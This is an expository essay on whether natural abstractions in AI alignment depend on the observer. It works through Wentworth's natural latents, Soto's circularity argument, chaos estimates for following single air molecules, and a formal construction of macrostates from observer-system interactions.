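# Embedded observers and the charge that natural abstractions depend on the observer's choices

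## Natural abstractions and the charge of hidden choices

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world itself favours certain high-level descriptions, such as the temperature of a gas or the speed of a turning gear, so very different minds will end up using much the same concepts. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue), has developed the idea since about 2020. Critics object that a description looks natural only after somebody has chosen what to measure, what counts as far away and what to predict, so defenders of the hypothesis are attributing to the world what comes from their own choices. Defenders reply that observers are physical things too, and that these matters are settled for them by physics. Judging this reply requires some vocabulary from statistical mechanics, which relates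 the behaviour of bulk matter to the motion of its particles.

### A box of gas

The microstate of a gas in a sealed box is a complete description of the gas at one moment. If the gas has N molecules, treated as classical points, its microstate consists of 6N numbers, three for each molecule's position and three for its momentum. A pressure gauge on the wall shows only one number. A huge number of microstates would produce the same reading, so the gauge in effect sorts the microstates into classes, one for each reading. A partition is any division of all the microstates into non-overlapping classes, and each class is a macrostate. To coarse-grain a system is to describe it only by its macrostate.

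Suppose the box holds only four molecules, and we record only whether each is in the left half or the right half. There are 2⁴ = 16 microstates. Counting the molecules on the left groups these microstates into five macrostates, which contain 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 microstates. This partition is sensible, but it is one of 10,480,142,147 ways to partition the sixteen microstates, and most of them correspond to nothing anyone would think of measuring. The dispute over natural abstractions is about what, if anything, distinguishes the left-count from the other partitions.

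Comparing partitions requires a measure of how much information one quantity gives about another. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, in bits. The mutual information between X and Y, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), is the average drop in that uncertainty on learning X; it is zero when the two are independent. A summary statistic, which statisticians call a sufficient statistic, is a function f of data X that keeps all the information in X about a stated target Y, so that P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)). Whether f is a summary statistic therefore depends on the target. With all sixteen microstates of the toy gas equally likely, the left-count determines exactly how many molecules are on the right, but it supplies only about 0.22 of the one bit needed to know which side molecule number 1 is on.

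### The hypothesis and its formal version

The hypothesis makes one claim about the world and another about minds. In a set of slides, Wentworth describes everyday abstraction as summarising the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant "far away". The claim about the world is that such summaries exist and have far fewer dimensions than the chunk itself. For example, a mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction but not the motion of each hair, because noise swamps the effects of the hairs before they reach the mouse.

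Wentworth gives a more exact reason in *The Telephone Theorem*, which models the world on the party game where a whispered message passes down a line. Each layer of matter passes information to the next, and information about the source can only shrink on the way. Since it cannot fall below zero, it must level off, and each layer then passes on what is left almost perfectly. For a box of gas, with successive moments as the layers, the energy, the number of molecules and the volume survive, while the chaotic motion of the molecules wipes out the rest. Erik, Leon and Lawrence point out in *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critical review of Wentworth's programme, that results of this kind put no limit on how much information survives. No theorem yet proves that the summaries are small, so we know this only from observing our universe.

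The claim about minds, that a wide variety of cognitive systems converge on these summaries, does not follow from the claim about the world. A gear has a rotational speed ω and a temperature T, but a mind could in principle track only the combination aω + bT for some odd choice of a and b. Convergence requires that minds settle on ω and T themselves, or on something close to them. A natural abstraction is therefore a summary that many kinds of mind should reach because of how the world is.

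The evidence is mixed on whether different observers form the same abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be hard if they did not already divide the world much as adults do. They also note that separately trained neural networks often develop similar internal representations. Erik and colleagues list similar findings alongside contrary ones. Separate training runs of the language model BERT generalise differently, and networks that learn a small algebraic task arrive at different representations even with the same architecture and data order.

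Wentworth and Lorell also give the most developed formal candidate for a natural abstraction, the natural latent. A latent is a variable included in a model to explain the observed data. If a system is divided into parts X₁, …, Xₙ, a variable Λ is a natural latent over them when it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: the parts are independent of one another given Λ, that is, P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
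- Redundancy: each part on its own determines Λ, that is, for every i there is a function fᵢ with Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ).

Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium, with well-separated chunks of it as the parts and temperature as Λ. Any one chunk is enough to estimate the temperature well, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about the state of another. Mediation requires Λ to contain enough information, while redundancy limits how much it can contain. Temperature together with the exact position of one molecule would still mediate, but the position could not be estimated from distant chunks. A constant is trivially redundant but does not mediate, because it accounts for none of the correlation between chunks.

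Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so redundancy becomes H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i, where ε is a small number of bits. Mediation becomes a similar bound on the divergence between the true joint distribution and the factorised one. Looser versions of redundancy require only that many different subsets of the parts are each enough to estimate Λ.

### Queries, distance and variables

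All of this requires inputs that somebody supplies, and part of the programme's history is the attempt to get rid of them. Wentworth's early formalisation began with queries, which are questions about the world that an abstraction should help to answer, such as whether a gas's pressure is 12 torr while its volume is one cubic metre. The abstract model keeps exactly the information from a detailed model that bears on a given set of queries. Wentworth saw the problem at once, and concedes in *Public Static* that if one may choose the queries to suit the map, anything counts as a high-level map of anything.

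Wentworth first tried to answer the charge in *What is Abstraction?* by looking for large sets of queries that all need roughly the same information, and treating the existence of such sets as a property of the territory. A reader objected with an invented concept, in which a stretch of DNA is "ana" if the MD5 hash, a scrambling function, turns it into a prime number. The concept is useless to nearly everyone, but indispensable to an agent that wants as much ana DNA as possible, or to a detective who knows only that the culprit's DNA is ana. Wentworth replied that writing DNA as a string of four symbols serves a far wider range of goals than the hash does. That is surely true of the goals people have, but extending the claim to goals in general requires some way of counting goals, which the reply does not provide.

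The same dependence arises in physics. The renormalisation group is a family of techniques for replacing a fine-grained description with a coarser one, scale by scale. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick observe in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) that it makes sense to talk about the accuracy of such a scheme only after specifying which macroscopic variables are of interest. Judging the scheme therefore requires a choice, even though the physics alone seems to determine what matters.

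*Public Static* therefore replaces free queries with distance. Let X be the thing to summarise and Y anything far from it, meaning that many noisy variables lie between them. The abstraction of X is whatever survives the noise and still bears on Y. This is an improvement because nobody chooses the noise, but someone still chooses the layers. In the Telephone Theorem, the layers are Markov blankets, sets of variables that screen off everything inside from everything outside, and Wentworth says that we may "choose any nested sequence of Markov blankets which we please". Different sequences can give different abstractions. The choice of distance also matters. The speed of a gear is relevant to someone standing a few feet away but, as Erik and colleagues remark, an irrelevant detail in another galaxy.

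Later definitions, such as the natural latent, drop distance and use only the joint probability distribution over a set of variables, but they still depend on which variables are chosen. Erik and colleagues show how much this choice matters with an example of two particles on a line. A fair coin puts both particles near +1 or both near −1, and each then receives a small, independent, normally distributed displacement of the same spread. The two positions share almost exactly one bit, the side of the line the particles are on, and this bit is a natural latent. If the system is described instead by its centre of mass and separation, the two variables are independent, so they share no information and have only a trivial natural latent. Both descriptions are routine in physics and carry the same total information.

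How finely the system is divided also matters. When a thousand rolls of a biased die are split into two halves, the bias is an approximate natural latent, since either half gives a good estimate of it. The redundancy condition fails if each roll is a separate part, because one roll gives very little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that they rely on such choices. Their theorem on when one agent's latents must be functions of another's assumes that the agents already agree on "*some* way to break up X" into observables. The slides also state that "we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional."

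In 2023, Erik and colleagues knew of no good theory for extracting the right set of variables from a system, though most systems may have an obviously right one. The free choice has moved from the queries to the layers, and from the layers to the variables. This can be called relocation, in which a free choice reappears in another input of the argument meant to remove it.

### Soto's circularity argument

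In February 2024 Martín Soto, who works on AI safety, gave the objection its most general form. He began by asking why anyone can learn from one part of a data set and apply the lesson to the rest. The usual answer is that the macroscopic variables people track obey simple functions, because the underlying physics is local and symmetric. Soto then asked what a macroscopic variable is. Pressure, in the terms used above, is a partition of the microstates, so the usual answer leaves open why people use that partition rather than another.

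The microstates alone give no reason to single out pressure. One could justify choosing it because it is easy to derive from other variables, such as temperature, or because it helps to track things people care about, such as whether a human can survive in the room. But both justifications rely on other partitions of the microstates. Temperature is one, and the human's survival is another, since some arrangements of particles contain a living person and others do not. Soto concludes that which parts of physics count as interesting variables depends on the observer from the start.

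Soto also explains why the circle is so hard to notice. A human being is a macroscopic pattern that persists by staying within the macrostate "alive". High pressure can kill a person and is easy for a person to detect, both because the partition that defines the person shares a great deal of information with the partition that defines pressure. The exact position of a single electron is almost impossible to track, but it is also very unlikely to affect whether someone lives. So people find that the variables that matter to them are the ones they can follow, and they take this for a discovery about the world, when on Soto's account it is close to a tautology. He also suggests that patterns nobody recognises might coexist with ours in the same physics.

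Soto's point concerns the set of variables from which observers choose, so it differs from the familiar remark that people have different interests. A sailor attends to the wind and a chemist to the temperature, but each can read the other's instruments, and both choose from the same set of variables. The defender of natural abstractions has a good reply to the familiar remark, which is that most interests, however varied, call for much the same information. That reply doesn't answer Soto, because an interest in staying alive or in making money is already an interest in certain macrostates. Agreement among interests therefore shows only that partitions of one family support one another.

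In the toy gas, let A be the number of molecules in the left half, and let B be whether a small animal in the right half suffocates, which happens when all four molecules are on the left. A completely determines B, which seems an excellent reason to keep track of A. Now shuffle the sixteen microstates by any fixed rule, and let A′ and B′ be the partitions that result from applying A and B after the shuffle. With all microstates equally likely, A′ determines B′ just as completely. Anyone who recommends tracking A because it determines B must therefore accept the same argument for tracking A′, which determines B′, even though A′ will usually look like gibberish.

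Circularity need not be fatal. Two equations can each define one unknown in terms of the other and still have a single solution. Clustering algorithms are circular in the same way, since the clusters determine which points belong to them and the points determine the clusters. Soto's circle is a more serious problem because it has as many solutions as there are shuffles. Clustering would not help, since somebody has to choose the axes along which the points lie before any clusters appear. Choosing among these solutions requires more than a list of microstates and their probabilities. The extra information could be the laws by which the microstates change or the physical make-up of the observer. The defenders appeal to the observer's make-up, answering that observers do not choose what they can distinguish.

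The dispute matters to researchers who hope to find human concepts inside an AI system. If the structure of the world determines the concepts, researchers know roughly what to look for in a network, and can expect even a system quite unlike a human to have something that corresponds to "tree" or "person". If the observer's choices determine them, the search may succeed today only because present systems learn from photographs and text made by people, which already reflect how humans divide up the world. A system with other sensors and other training could then predict the world well using concepts that don't match human ones, and success with current models would be weak evidence that the search would work on it.

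## The reply that observers do not choose what they can distinguish

The appeal to the observer's make-up comes from a conversation between Soto and Wentworth published in February 2024. Soto began by asking whether anyone had written up the claim that natural abstractions depend on one's goals. He suggested, for example, that someone who cared about the exact position of one particular molecule would have no use for the concept of pressure.

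Wentworth disagreed. Suppose this person has data on a gas now and wants to predict where the molecule will be later. Unless the two times are very close together, pressure, volume and temperature contain nearly all the information in the data about the later state of the gas. The molecule's position is part of that later state, so these three numbers are a summary statistic for it too.

Soto was not persuaded. The partitions by pressure and by the molecule's position cut across each other, because the molecules are interchangeable in the gas. A pressure reading gives no information about where any one of them is, so tracking pressure would not help this person.

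Both of them are right, because when the data contain almost no information about a target, almost any function of the data counts as a summary statistic for it, even a constant. Wentworth had noticed an extreme case. If the target is the tenth most significant bit of the molecule's position, no realistic data improve on a blind guess, and the best summary is empty. Much the same is true of the position as a whole, since the shape of the box limits where the molecule can be, and pressure and temperature add nothing to that. So the example shows only that a person with this odd interest would do no better by tracking something other than pressure. It doesn't show that everyone needs pressure.

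Wentworth next replied, "Roughly speaking, you don't get to pick which macrostates to track." What an observer can distinguish depends on its observations, and afterwards it can only throw information away. For a gas, he argued, the limited precision of the observations already singles out pressure, volume and temperature. The observer can't follow a single molecule because the motion is chaotic, and small errors grow so fast that a forecast would need extraordinarily precise initial measurements.

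### What Wentworth conceded

Soto then restated the position in his own terms. An observer's receptors let it tell apart only certain partitions of the microstates, which make up the observable set S. The observer can choose only which information from S to discard, since it can't store or process everything. Pressure, volume and temperature count as natural because they keep almost all the information in S, or almost all that bears on some partition the observer cares about. An observer with different receptors would have a different S and so, possibly, different summaries. An observer cannot track a partition that it can't deduce from S, even if it wants to. Soto asked whether Wentworth disagreed with any of this, and Wentworth replied, "Yup, that all sounds right."

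Wentworth concedes here that pressure is natural for observers with a certain S, and that other observers might summarise the same gas differently. His reply also leaves room for goals to matter. S alone determines the natural abstraction if the abstraction must summarise the whole of S. But if it need only summarise what S reveals about one variable, someone has to choose that variable, and the choice can depend on their goals. His opening claim, that pressure stays natural whatever one cares about, therefore holds only for observers whose S is roughly like ours.

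Wentworth does not concede that S is up to the observer, or that the sets of different observers differ much in practice. He went on to argue that general intelligence leads agents to extend what they can track, which would make the starting differences matter less. But Soto's restatement follows from what Wentworth had already said, so it does not rest only on a "yup" in an informal exchange. If observations determine what one can distinguish, then different observations determine different distinctions.

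### The argument in premises

Neither of them set the reply out formally, but it amounts to this.

1. Observers are physical subsystems of the world they observe.
2. They interact with the rest of the world only through local channels of finite precision.
3. These channels fix which states of the world an observer can tell apart, and so fix S.
4. The same physics shapes the queries that observers pose.
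5. So neither S nor the queries are a free choice.

In episode 15 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Wentworth describes how *E. coli* finds sugar. Receptor molecules on its surface gain phosphate groups when they meet sugar and lose them at a regular rate, so the number of phosphates rises as the surrounding sugar increases. If the concentration then stays high, the number drifts back to its usual level. The bacterium can therefore tell rising from falling, but a steady high concentration leaves it in much the same state as a steady low one. A chemist with a sugar meter can tell those two apart. The bacterium did not choose to ignore the difference, and the distinction it does make is the one it needs to swim towards food.

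The claim about local channels has good support. As Wentworth says in the same interview, nothing in our universe acts directly on distant things, because influences travel no faster than light and must pass through whatever lies between. The claim about finite precision is also hard to dispute. A later online post, *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, points out that even a superintelligence would measure a gas's starting state with limited precision.

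The argument treats observers as physical subsystems, but identifying them may already require abstractions, which would make the argument partly circular. Wentworth tells AXRP that no fundamental physical barrier separates an agent from its environment, and that an agent is itself an abstraction. He also says that his mathematics does not yet address which agents the hypothesis covers.

The premise about queries is needed because, even with S fixed, an observer with limited memory has to discard something, and what it can do without depends on what it wants to know. Soto offers some support for the premise. He expects evolved creatures to have goals they can pursue using S, since the machinery for pursuing any other goal would be useless. This is plausible for animals, but it does not obviously apply to every system people might build.

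### Ten collisions in air

We can estimate how precise an observer would have to be to follow one molecule by treating the molecules of air as hard balls. At room temperature and pressure, each is about 0.36 nanometres across and moves at about 470 metres per second. Its mean free path, the average distance it travels between collisions, is about 67 nanometres, so it collides roughly every 0.14 nanoseconds.

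If the molecule's position is off by a tiny distance δ, it strikes the next molecule slightly off the expected point and leaves at an angle that is wrong by roughly δ/d, where d is the diameter. Over a free flight of length ℓ, this becomes an error in position of about δ × ℓ/d. Each collision therefore multiplies the error by ℓ/d, or 67/0.36, which is a little under 200.

Start with an error of 10⁻³⁰ metres, far smaller than an atomic nucleus. After five collisions it is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres. After nine it is half a nanometre, which is wider than the molecule, so the molecule may now miss its next partner altogether and hit a different one. The number of collisions needed for the error to reach the mean free path is

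n = ln(ℓ/δ) / ln(ℓ/d) ≈ 52.6 / 5.3 ≈ 10,

which takes about 1.4 nanoseconds. Better instruments hardly help, since measuring 200 times more precisely buys only one more collision. To follow the molecule for a full second, about seven billion collisions, an observer would need its starting position to some sixteen billion decimal places.

The error's growth rate is the most uncertain input. Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and classical mechanics*, uses slightly different figures for air and gets a factor of about 300 per collision. He warns that the effective factor may be several times smaller, since some flights are short and a collision can occasionally shrink an error, so he takes 10 as a cautious value. Even at that rate, the error of 10⁻³⁰ metres reaches the mean free path in 23 collisions, or a little over three nanoseconds. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025) separately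 estimates that a billiard ball's direction becomes completely uncertain after 16 collisions when the initial error is 10⁻³⁵ metres.

*Largest Lyapunov Exponent for Many Particle Systems at Low Densities*, by van Zon, van Beijeren and Dellago, also suggests that 200 is not too high. It studies the fastest rate at which small errors grow in a thin gas. When two molecules collide, each leaves with the larger of their two errors, multiplied by the usual factor, so large errors spread through the gas as they grow. For a very large number of molecules, the theory gives an exponential growth rate about 4.3 times as high as an estimate that follows one molecule among fixed obstacles. The paper's computer simulations of hard spheres agree with the theory.

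No real gas is perfectly isolated, either. In notes on chaos, Hammett cites a textbook exercise in which the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the universe completely changes the paths of air molecules after about 60 collisions, which take less than nine nanoseconds at the rate above.

All of these estimates treat molecules as classical balls with exact positions, which they are not. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated how far quantum uncertainty spreads a nitrogen molecule's path before its first collision. Even with the starting state that minimises the spread, they found an uncertainty of 2.9 nanometres in how far off-centre the collision will be, against a molecular radius of 0.16 nanometres. Their mean free path for air, 340 nanometres, is about five times the usual value, but with 67 nanometres their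 formula still gives an uncertainty of about 1.3 nanometres. So it is uncertain from the start which molecule will be hit, and the ten collisions come from an idealised model. This helps Wentworth, because even an observer with perfect eyes and instruments would face the same limit.

### What the calculation rules out

In ordinary air, the present position of one molecule is useless for predicting anything more than a few nanoseconds ahead. This is true for every observer, including one who cares only about that molecule's position.

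The dynamics also affect prediction, which Soto's shuffling argument leaves out. That argument concerns only what one partition reveals about another at the same moment. Nearly every shuffled partition is hard to predict because it depends on a mass of microscopic detail. *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* shows how severe this is with a function that takes a million bits and returns one, where a coin flip has fixed the output for each possible input. Somebody who knows all but 50 of the input bits still faces 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, whose outputs split almost exactly evenly between 0 and 1, so the known bits provide less than 10⁻¹⁵ of a bit of information about the output. Almost all functions of many bits behave this way, and predictions about a gas come to resemble them as time passes, except for predictions about conserved quantities such as energy.

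Coarse variables other than pressure may also be worth tracking. A sound wave in a box, for example, is a collective motion of many molecules, and it can far outlast any one molecule's path. The online discussion *is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds* asks whether a forecaster could say which half of a one-metre cube holding a mole of argon will contain more atoms 20 seconds later, if the forecaster knows everything except the position of one atom, which is uncertain by a tenth of a nanometre. The participants disagree, and nobody does the full calculation. One commenter doubts that the forecast would work, but thinks it plausible that a 300-hertz tone in the box would lose only a small fraction of its energy with each cycle, with a quality factor in the thousands. At that rate, the tone would ring for a second or more, hundreds of millions of times longer than the 1.4 nanoseconds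 above. An observer able to hear the tone would have good reason to track it, though a pressure gauge that averages over several seconds would miss it.

The same is true of the weather, on a larger scale. Hammett remarks that no amount of flapping by butterflies will make it snow in New York in July, though it might make it rain six times that month instead of seven. The season, the prevailing wind and the position of a storm are predictable for different lengths of time, and chaos alone does not determine which of them an observer should follow.

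Conservation does not fully determine what to track either. In a perfectly isolated classical box, the total energy stays exactly constant, so whether its thirtieth digit is odd or even is also conserved. Nobody tracks that digit because nobody can measure it. To get from the conservation of energy to the conclusion that energy should be tracked to a particular precision, we have to consider what observers can measure.

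The result also depends on the setting. In an ultra-high vacuum the mean free path is a kilometre or more, so a molecule crosses a laboratory chamber without hitting another. Its current position and velocity predict very well where it will be a thousandth of a second later. Even in ordinary air, an observer that acted within a tenth of a nanosecond could use a single molecule's position and velocity, at least in the classical model. Wentworth's proviso that the two times be "not too close together" causes no problem for human purposes, but it again raises the question of what counts as far away.

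### Relative and arbitrary

Soto's restatement makes natural abstractions relative to an observer, which does not by itself make them arbitrary. Something is relative to an observer if it depends on facts about that observer. It is arbitrary if all the facts about the observer and the world still leave several answers open and nothing favours one of them. The distance to the horizon, for example, is about five kilometres from a beach and about 36 from a cliff a hundred metres high. It depends on where the observer stands, but the observer does not choose how far away the horizon is from a given place.

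A reader of the conversation raised a similar point, complaining that people who learn that macrostates depend on our senses tend to assume that the world allows any abstraction. Soto answered that nobody denies that the world shapes our descriptions of it, but that it could still lead different observers to descriptions that don't translate into one another. We have to look at the details to find out whether our world does so.

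The reply to the circularity argument therefore rebuts the charge that people could just as well have sorted the microstates some other way, because a given body with given senses has no such freedom. It does not rebut the charge that the sorting depends on the body, a point Wentworth has accepted.

An unchosen S is also not enough to support the natural abstraction hypothesis. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, imagines a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Two observers in different beams receive different data, even if neither chose anything, and Wentworth agrees that the abstractions can differ with direction. The hypothesis is that observers' abstractions converge, so if all observers were placed like these two, it would fail even though every premise of the reply could be true.

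The observer in the beam chooses nothing, but a theorist who wants to say what the natural abstractions of the house are must first say for which observers. Soto considers avoiding this by calling a variable natural if it is a good summary on average, over all observers or some class of them. He admits that it would be tricky to decide what "on average" means. A theorist would have to decide how much weight to give bacteria, and how much to give machines that nobody has built yet.

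### Removing, narrowing and relocating a choice

An argument from physics can do three different things to a free choice of variables.

- It removes the choice if the dynamics alone yield the variables, so that a theorist could derive them without mentioning an observer.
- It narrows the choice if the dynamics exclude some candidates and leave others standing.
- It relocates the choice if the variables follow only once someone has named an observer.

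One argument can both narrow the observer's choice and relocate it. The collision calculation narrows it by ruling out, for every observer, the positions of single molecules and nearly all the shuffled partitions as guides to the later state of ordinary air. Pressure, temperature, sound waves and winds remain as options, and the calculation does not rank them.

The argument from S moves the choice from the variables to the observer. If the observer is a bacterium, the variables include whether the sugar is rising or falling, while if it is a chemist, they include how much sugar there is. How serious this is depends on how much physics allows S to vary between observers. If any set of partitions could be the S of some possible observer, then Soto's shuffles return as a choice among observers, and the reply has gained very little. If physical interactions allow only certain kinds of S, they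 permanently remove part of the choice.

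## How a physical interaction divides states into macrostates

In *The Road to Maxwell's Demon*, a 2012 book on the foundations of statistical mechanics, the philosophers of physics Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker explain how a physical interaction could determine which states an observer can tell apart. They define a macrostate as a set of microstates that an observer cannot distinguish. These sets may differ between observers, so macrostates are relative to an observer. Hemmo and Shenker still regard them as objective, because what an observer can distinguish depends on how its own physical state is correlated with the state of the system. Someone who reads a thermometer doesn't know the exact microstate of the gas, but this ignorance also results from the correlation.

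This agrees with the third premise of the reply, that an observer's channels fix its observable set S. *How macrostates come about?* by Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó defines the idea exactly, so one can check how much the interaction determines and how much someone has to supply beforehand.

### The accessible region

Let x be a microstate of the observer, which may be a person or an instrument, and z a microstate of the system. A joint microstate is a pair (x, z), so the joint state space is the product of the two separate state spaces. If the observer and system did not interact, every pair would be possible. An interaction rules some pairs out. For example, once a thermometer has settled in a hot gas, pairs in which the gas is hot and the mercury is near the bottom of the tube are excluded. The pairs that remain possible make up the accessible region, A.

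The shape of A determines how much the observer's state reveals about the system. If each x can occur with only one z, and each z with only one x, the observer's microstate determines the system's exact microstate. Suppose instead that A consists of two separate blocks, each containing every combination of one group of observer microstates with one group of system microstates. The observer's state then reveals which group the system is in, but not which microstate within that group.

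To make this precise, Gömöri and colleagues use two maps between sets of microstates. For a set B of observer microstates, let Sys(B) be the set of system microstates that can occur together with some member of B:

Sys(B) = { z : (x, z) is in A for some x in B }.

For a set C of system microstates, Obs(C) is likewise the set of observer microstates that can occur together with some member of C. A partition P of the observer's microstates and a partition Q of the system's match if Sys maps the classes of P to exactly the classes of Q, and Obs maps the classes of Q back to exactly the classes of P. Both partitions leave out microstates that never appear in A. The system's macrostates, relative to this observer and this A, are the classes of any Q that has a matching P.

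For example, a gauge attached to the toy gas of four molecules has five states, 0 to 4, and always shows the number of molecules in the left half. There are 5 × 16 = 80 pairs of a gauge state and a gas microstate, of which 16 are accessible. Sys({3}) is the set of four microstates with three molecules on the left, and Obs maps that set back to {3}. The same holds for the other readings, so the five left-count classes are macrostates relative to this gauge.

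### Finding the macrostates from A alone

Gömöri and colleagues show that the definition can be applied without first proposing two partitions and testing whether they match. They call two accessible pairs projectively connectible if one can be reached from the other in a finite number of steps inside A, each of which keeps either the observer's microstate or the system's microstate fixed. If the joint states were squares on a chessboard, each step would be a rook's move between squares in A that may jump over squares outside A.

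A can now be divided into blocks so that no chain leads from one block to another. Each block determines a set of system microstates, namely those that appear in it. The main result, Proposition 1, is that these sets are exactly the macrostates defined earlier.

The first half of the proof starts with blocks that no chain connects. Their projections onto the observer's states cannot overlap, because two pairs with the same x are one step apart. The same holds for the system's states, so the projections partition each state space. Any accessible pair whose x lies in a block's projection is one step from that block and so belongs to it. Sys therefore leads from the block's projection onto the observer's states to its projection onto the system's states, and Obs leads back.

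The other half starts with two matching partitions. Each block consists of all the accessible pairs whose x lies in a given class. Because the partitions match, these are also the accessible pairs whose z lies in the corresponding class. A step that keeps either x or z the same therefore stays in the block, so no chain of such steps can leave it.

A and the split into observer and system therefore determine a single finest partition, which puts two pairs in the same class whenever a chain connects them. Every other matching partition comes from merging classes of this one. The exact counterpart of Soto's S is the finest partition together with everything an observer can get by discarding distinctions from it. For the toy gauge, the finest partition has five classes, which can be merged in 52 ways, counting the option of merging none. An observer with a separate state for each of the sixteen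 microstates would have all 10,480,142,147 partitions available. A limited channel thus removes nearly all the options, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining ones the observer uses.

### Two observers of one system

Gömöri and colleagues then add a second observer, with microstates y, so the accessible region consists of triples (x, y, z). In three small examples, the accessible triples and resulting finest partitions of the system are as follows.

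| Case | Accessible triples | Relative to the first observer | Relative to the second observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different partitions | (x₁, y₁, z₁), (x₁, y₂, z₂), (x₂, y₂, z₃) | {z₁, z₂}, {z₃} | {z₁}, {z₂, z₃} |
| A common partition | (x₁, y₁, z₁), (x₂, y₂, z₁), (x₃, y₃, z₂) | {z₁}, {z₂} | {z₁}, {z₂} |
| Agreement about nothing in the system | (x₁, y₁, z₁), (x₁, y₁, z₂), (x₂, y₂, z₁), (x₂, y₂, z₂) | {z₁, z₂} | {z₁, z₂} |

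When the partitions differ, the first observer's state x₁ occurs with both z₁ and z₂, so that observer cannot separate them. The second observer can separate z₁ from z₂ but not z₂ from z₃. Any partition available to both must keep z₁ with z₂ and z₂ with z₃, which leaves only the trivial partition, with a single class. A thermometer and a pressure gauge likewise divide the microstates of a gas differently. Macrostates that are objective in Hemmo and Shenker's sense can therefore still differ between observers.

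With a common partition, both observers can tell z₁ from z₂. The first is in x₁ or x₂ when the system is in z₁ and in x₃ when it is in z₂, and the second behaves the same way. But while the system is in z₁, x₁ always occurs with y₁ and x₂ with y₂, so even here, part of the agreement between the observers is not about the system.

In the last example, none of the observers' agreement reflects the system's state. Anyone who knows the first observer's state can infer the second's with certainty, yet either state is compatible with both z₁ and z₂. Two gauges would behave like this if a shared power supply drove their readings up and down together. The example also shows why matching has to work in both directions. Sys maps both {x₁} and {x₂} to {z₁, z₂}, which gives a partition of the system's states, though a trivial one. Only the map back shows that the observer's two states do not correspond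 to two classes of the system.

Defenders of natural abstractions cite agreement between minds as evidence. The example shows that agreement is not enough, and that what the observers agree on must also be checked for correlation with the system. Gömöri and colleagues show that if a partition of the first observer's states matches a partition of the system's, and the second observer's states are perfectly correlated with that same partition, then the second observer tracks the same macrostates. They apply this to a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer in one gas. The definitions don't guarantee that the two instruments will agree. Since they do agree in practice, and each is correlated with the gas, the natural explanation is a common cause, the temperature of the gas.

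### One stray pair

These definitions depend only on which pairs are possible, not on how probable they are, so a single rare pair can eliminate a nontrivial partition. For example, the first observer in the case of different partitions has the accessible pairs (x₁, z₁), (x₁, z₂) and (x₂, z₃) with the system. If the instrument occasionally sticks at x₁ when it should move to x₂, the pair (x₁, z₃) also becomes accessible. Then x₁ occurs with all three system microstates and z₃ connects x₁ to x₂, so a chain leads from any pair to any other and only the trivial partition remains.

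The instrument itself is hardly worse. Suppose the three system microstates are equally likely and the instrument sticks in one z₃ case out of a thousand. The mutual information between instrument and system falls from 0.918 bits to 0.914. In practice the instrument still separates z₃ from the other two microstates, but under the strict definition it no longer separates any of them. The toy gauge is only slightly more robust. Four stray pairs, one joining each reading to the next, leave the whole space as its only macrostate.

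A more physical example shows that a tiny variation in total energy can remove a division into macrostates. A thermometer and a gas are sealed in a box with their total energy fixed exactly, and we ignore the small energy of contact between them. If the thermometer has energy e, the gas has the rest, so the strict definition divides the gas's microstates by energy, one of the quantities that Wentworth expects to be natural. If the total energy can instead vary by a billionth of a joule, we can raise the gas's energy by that amount while holding the thermometer's microstate fixed, then lower the thermometer's energy by the same amount while holding the gas's microstate fixed. Enough repetitions lead from any division of the energy to any other, so the strict definition no longer divides the gas's microstates by energy.

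Gömöri and colleagues recognise that the strict definition does not suit every measurement. A thermometer measures temperature only once it and the gas have reached equilibrium, so they suggest either excluding the non-equilibrium microstates from A or weakening the definition. But excluding those microstates first requires a way to tell which microstates of the gas and thermometer are in equilibrium. Physicists usually define equilibrium in terms of macrostates, which the construction was supposed to produce.

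### Weaker definitions and what they need

The mildest weakening allows some of the observer's microstates to indicate nothing. This handles visible failures, such as a blank display. An instrument might go blank in any state of the system, but if we exclude the blank state, the remaining readings can still divide the system's microstates cleanly. The weakening doesn't help with the sticking instrument, because its faulty state looks exactly like a valid reading.

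The weakest definition that Gömöri and colleagues consider is statistical. It uses a function f that assigns a number to each microstate of the observer, such as the height of the mercury, and a function g that does the same for the system, such as the average kinetic energy of the molecules. The observer can discern macrostates in this weak sense if one can reliably infer the value of g from the value of f across the accessible pairs of microstates. A few outlying pairs make little difference to that reliability.

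This definition fits real thermometers much better, but it requires someone to choose f and g. Each is already a coarse-graining, since the height of the mercury groups the thermometer's microstates and the average kinetic energy groups those of the gas. The interaction constrains the choice, because for a given A most pairs of functions will show no useful relation, but it does not determine which pair to use. Maximizing mutual information does not determine the pair either. Discarding detail can never increase mutual information, so the two complete microstates always do at least as well as any summary of them. Loosening the strict definition to tolerate noise therefore brings back a free choice that the strict definition had removed, this time in the selection of f and g.

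A defender might try to derive g from the interaction by putting two microstates of the system in the same class whenever they give the observer's states the same probabilities. This works for the sticking instrument. Both z₁ and z₂ always produce x₁, while z₃ produces x₂ 999 times in a thousand, so the rule recovers the classes {z₁, z₂} and {z₃} without anyone choosing them. With a real thermometer, the rule would divide the gas much more finely than temperature does, because the thermometer's microstate contains far more than its reading. Impacts from individual gas molecules disturb the molecules of the glass in slightly different ways, so hardly any two microstates of the gas would give exactly the same probabilities for every microstate of the thermometer. To recover temperature, we would have to look only at the mercury level, which is a choice of f, or decide how large a difference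 in probability to ignore.

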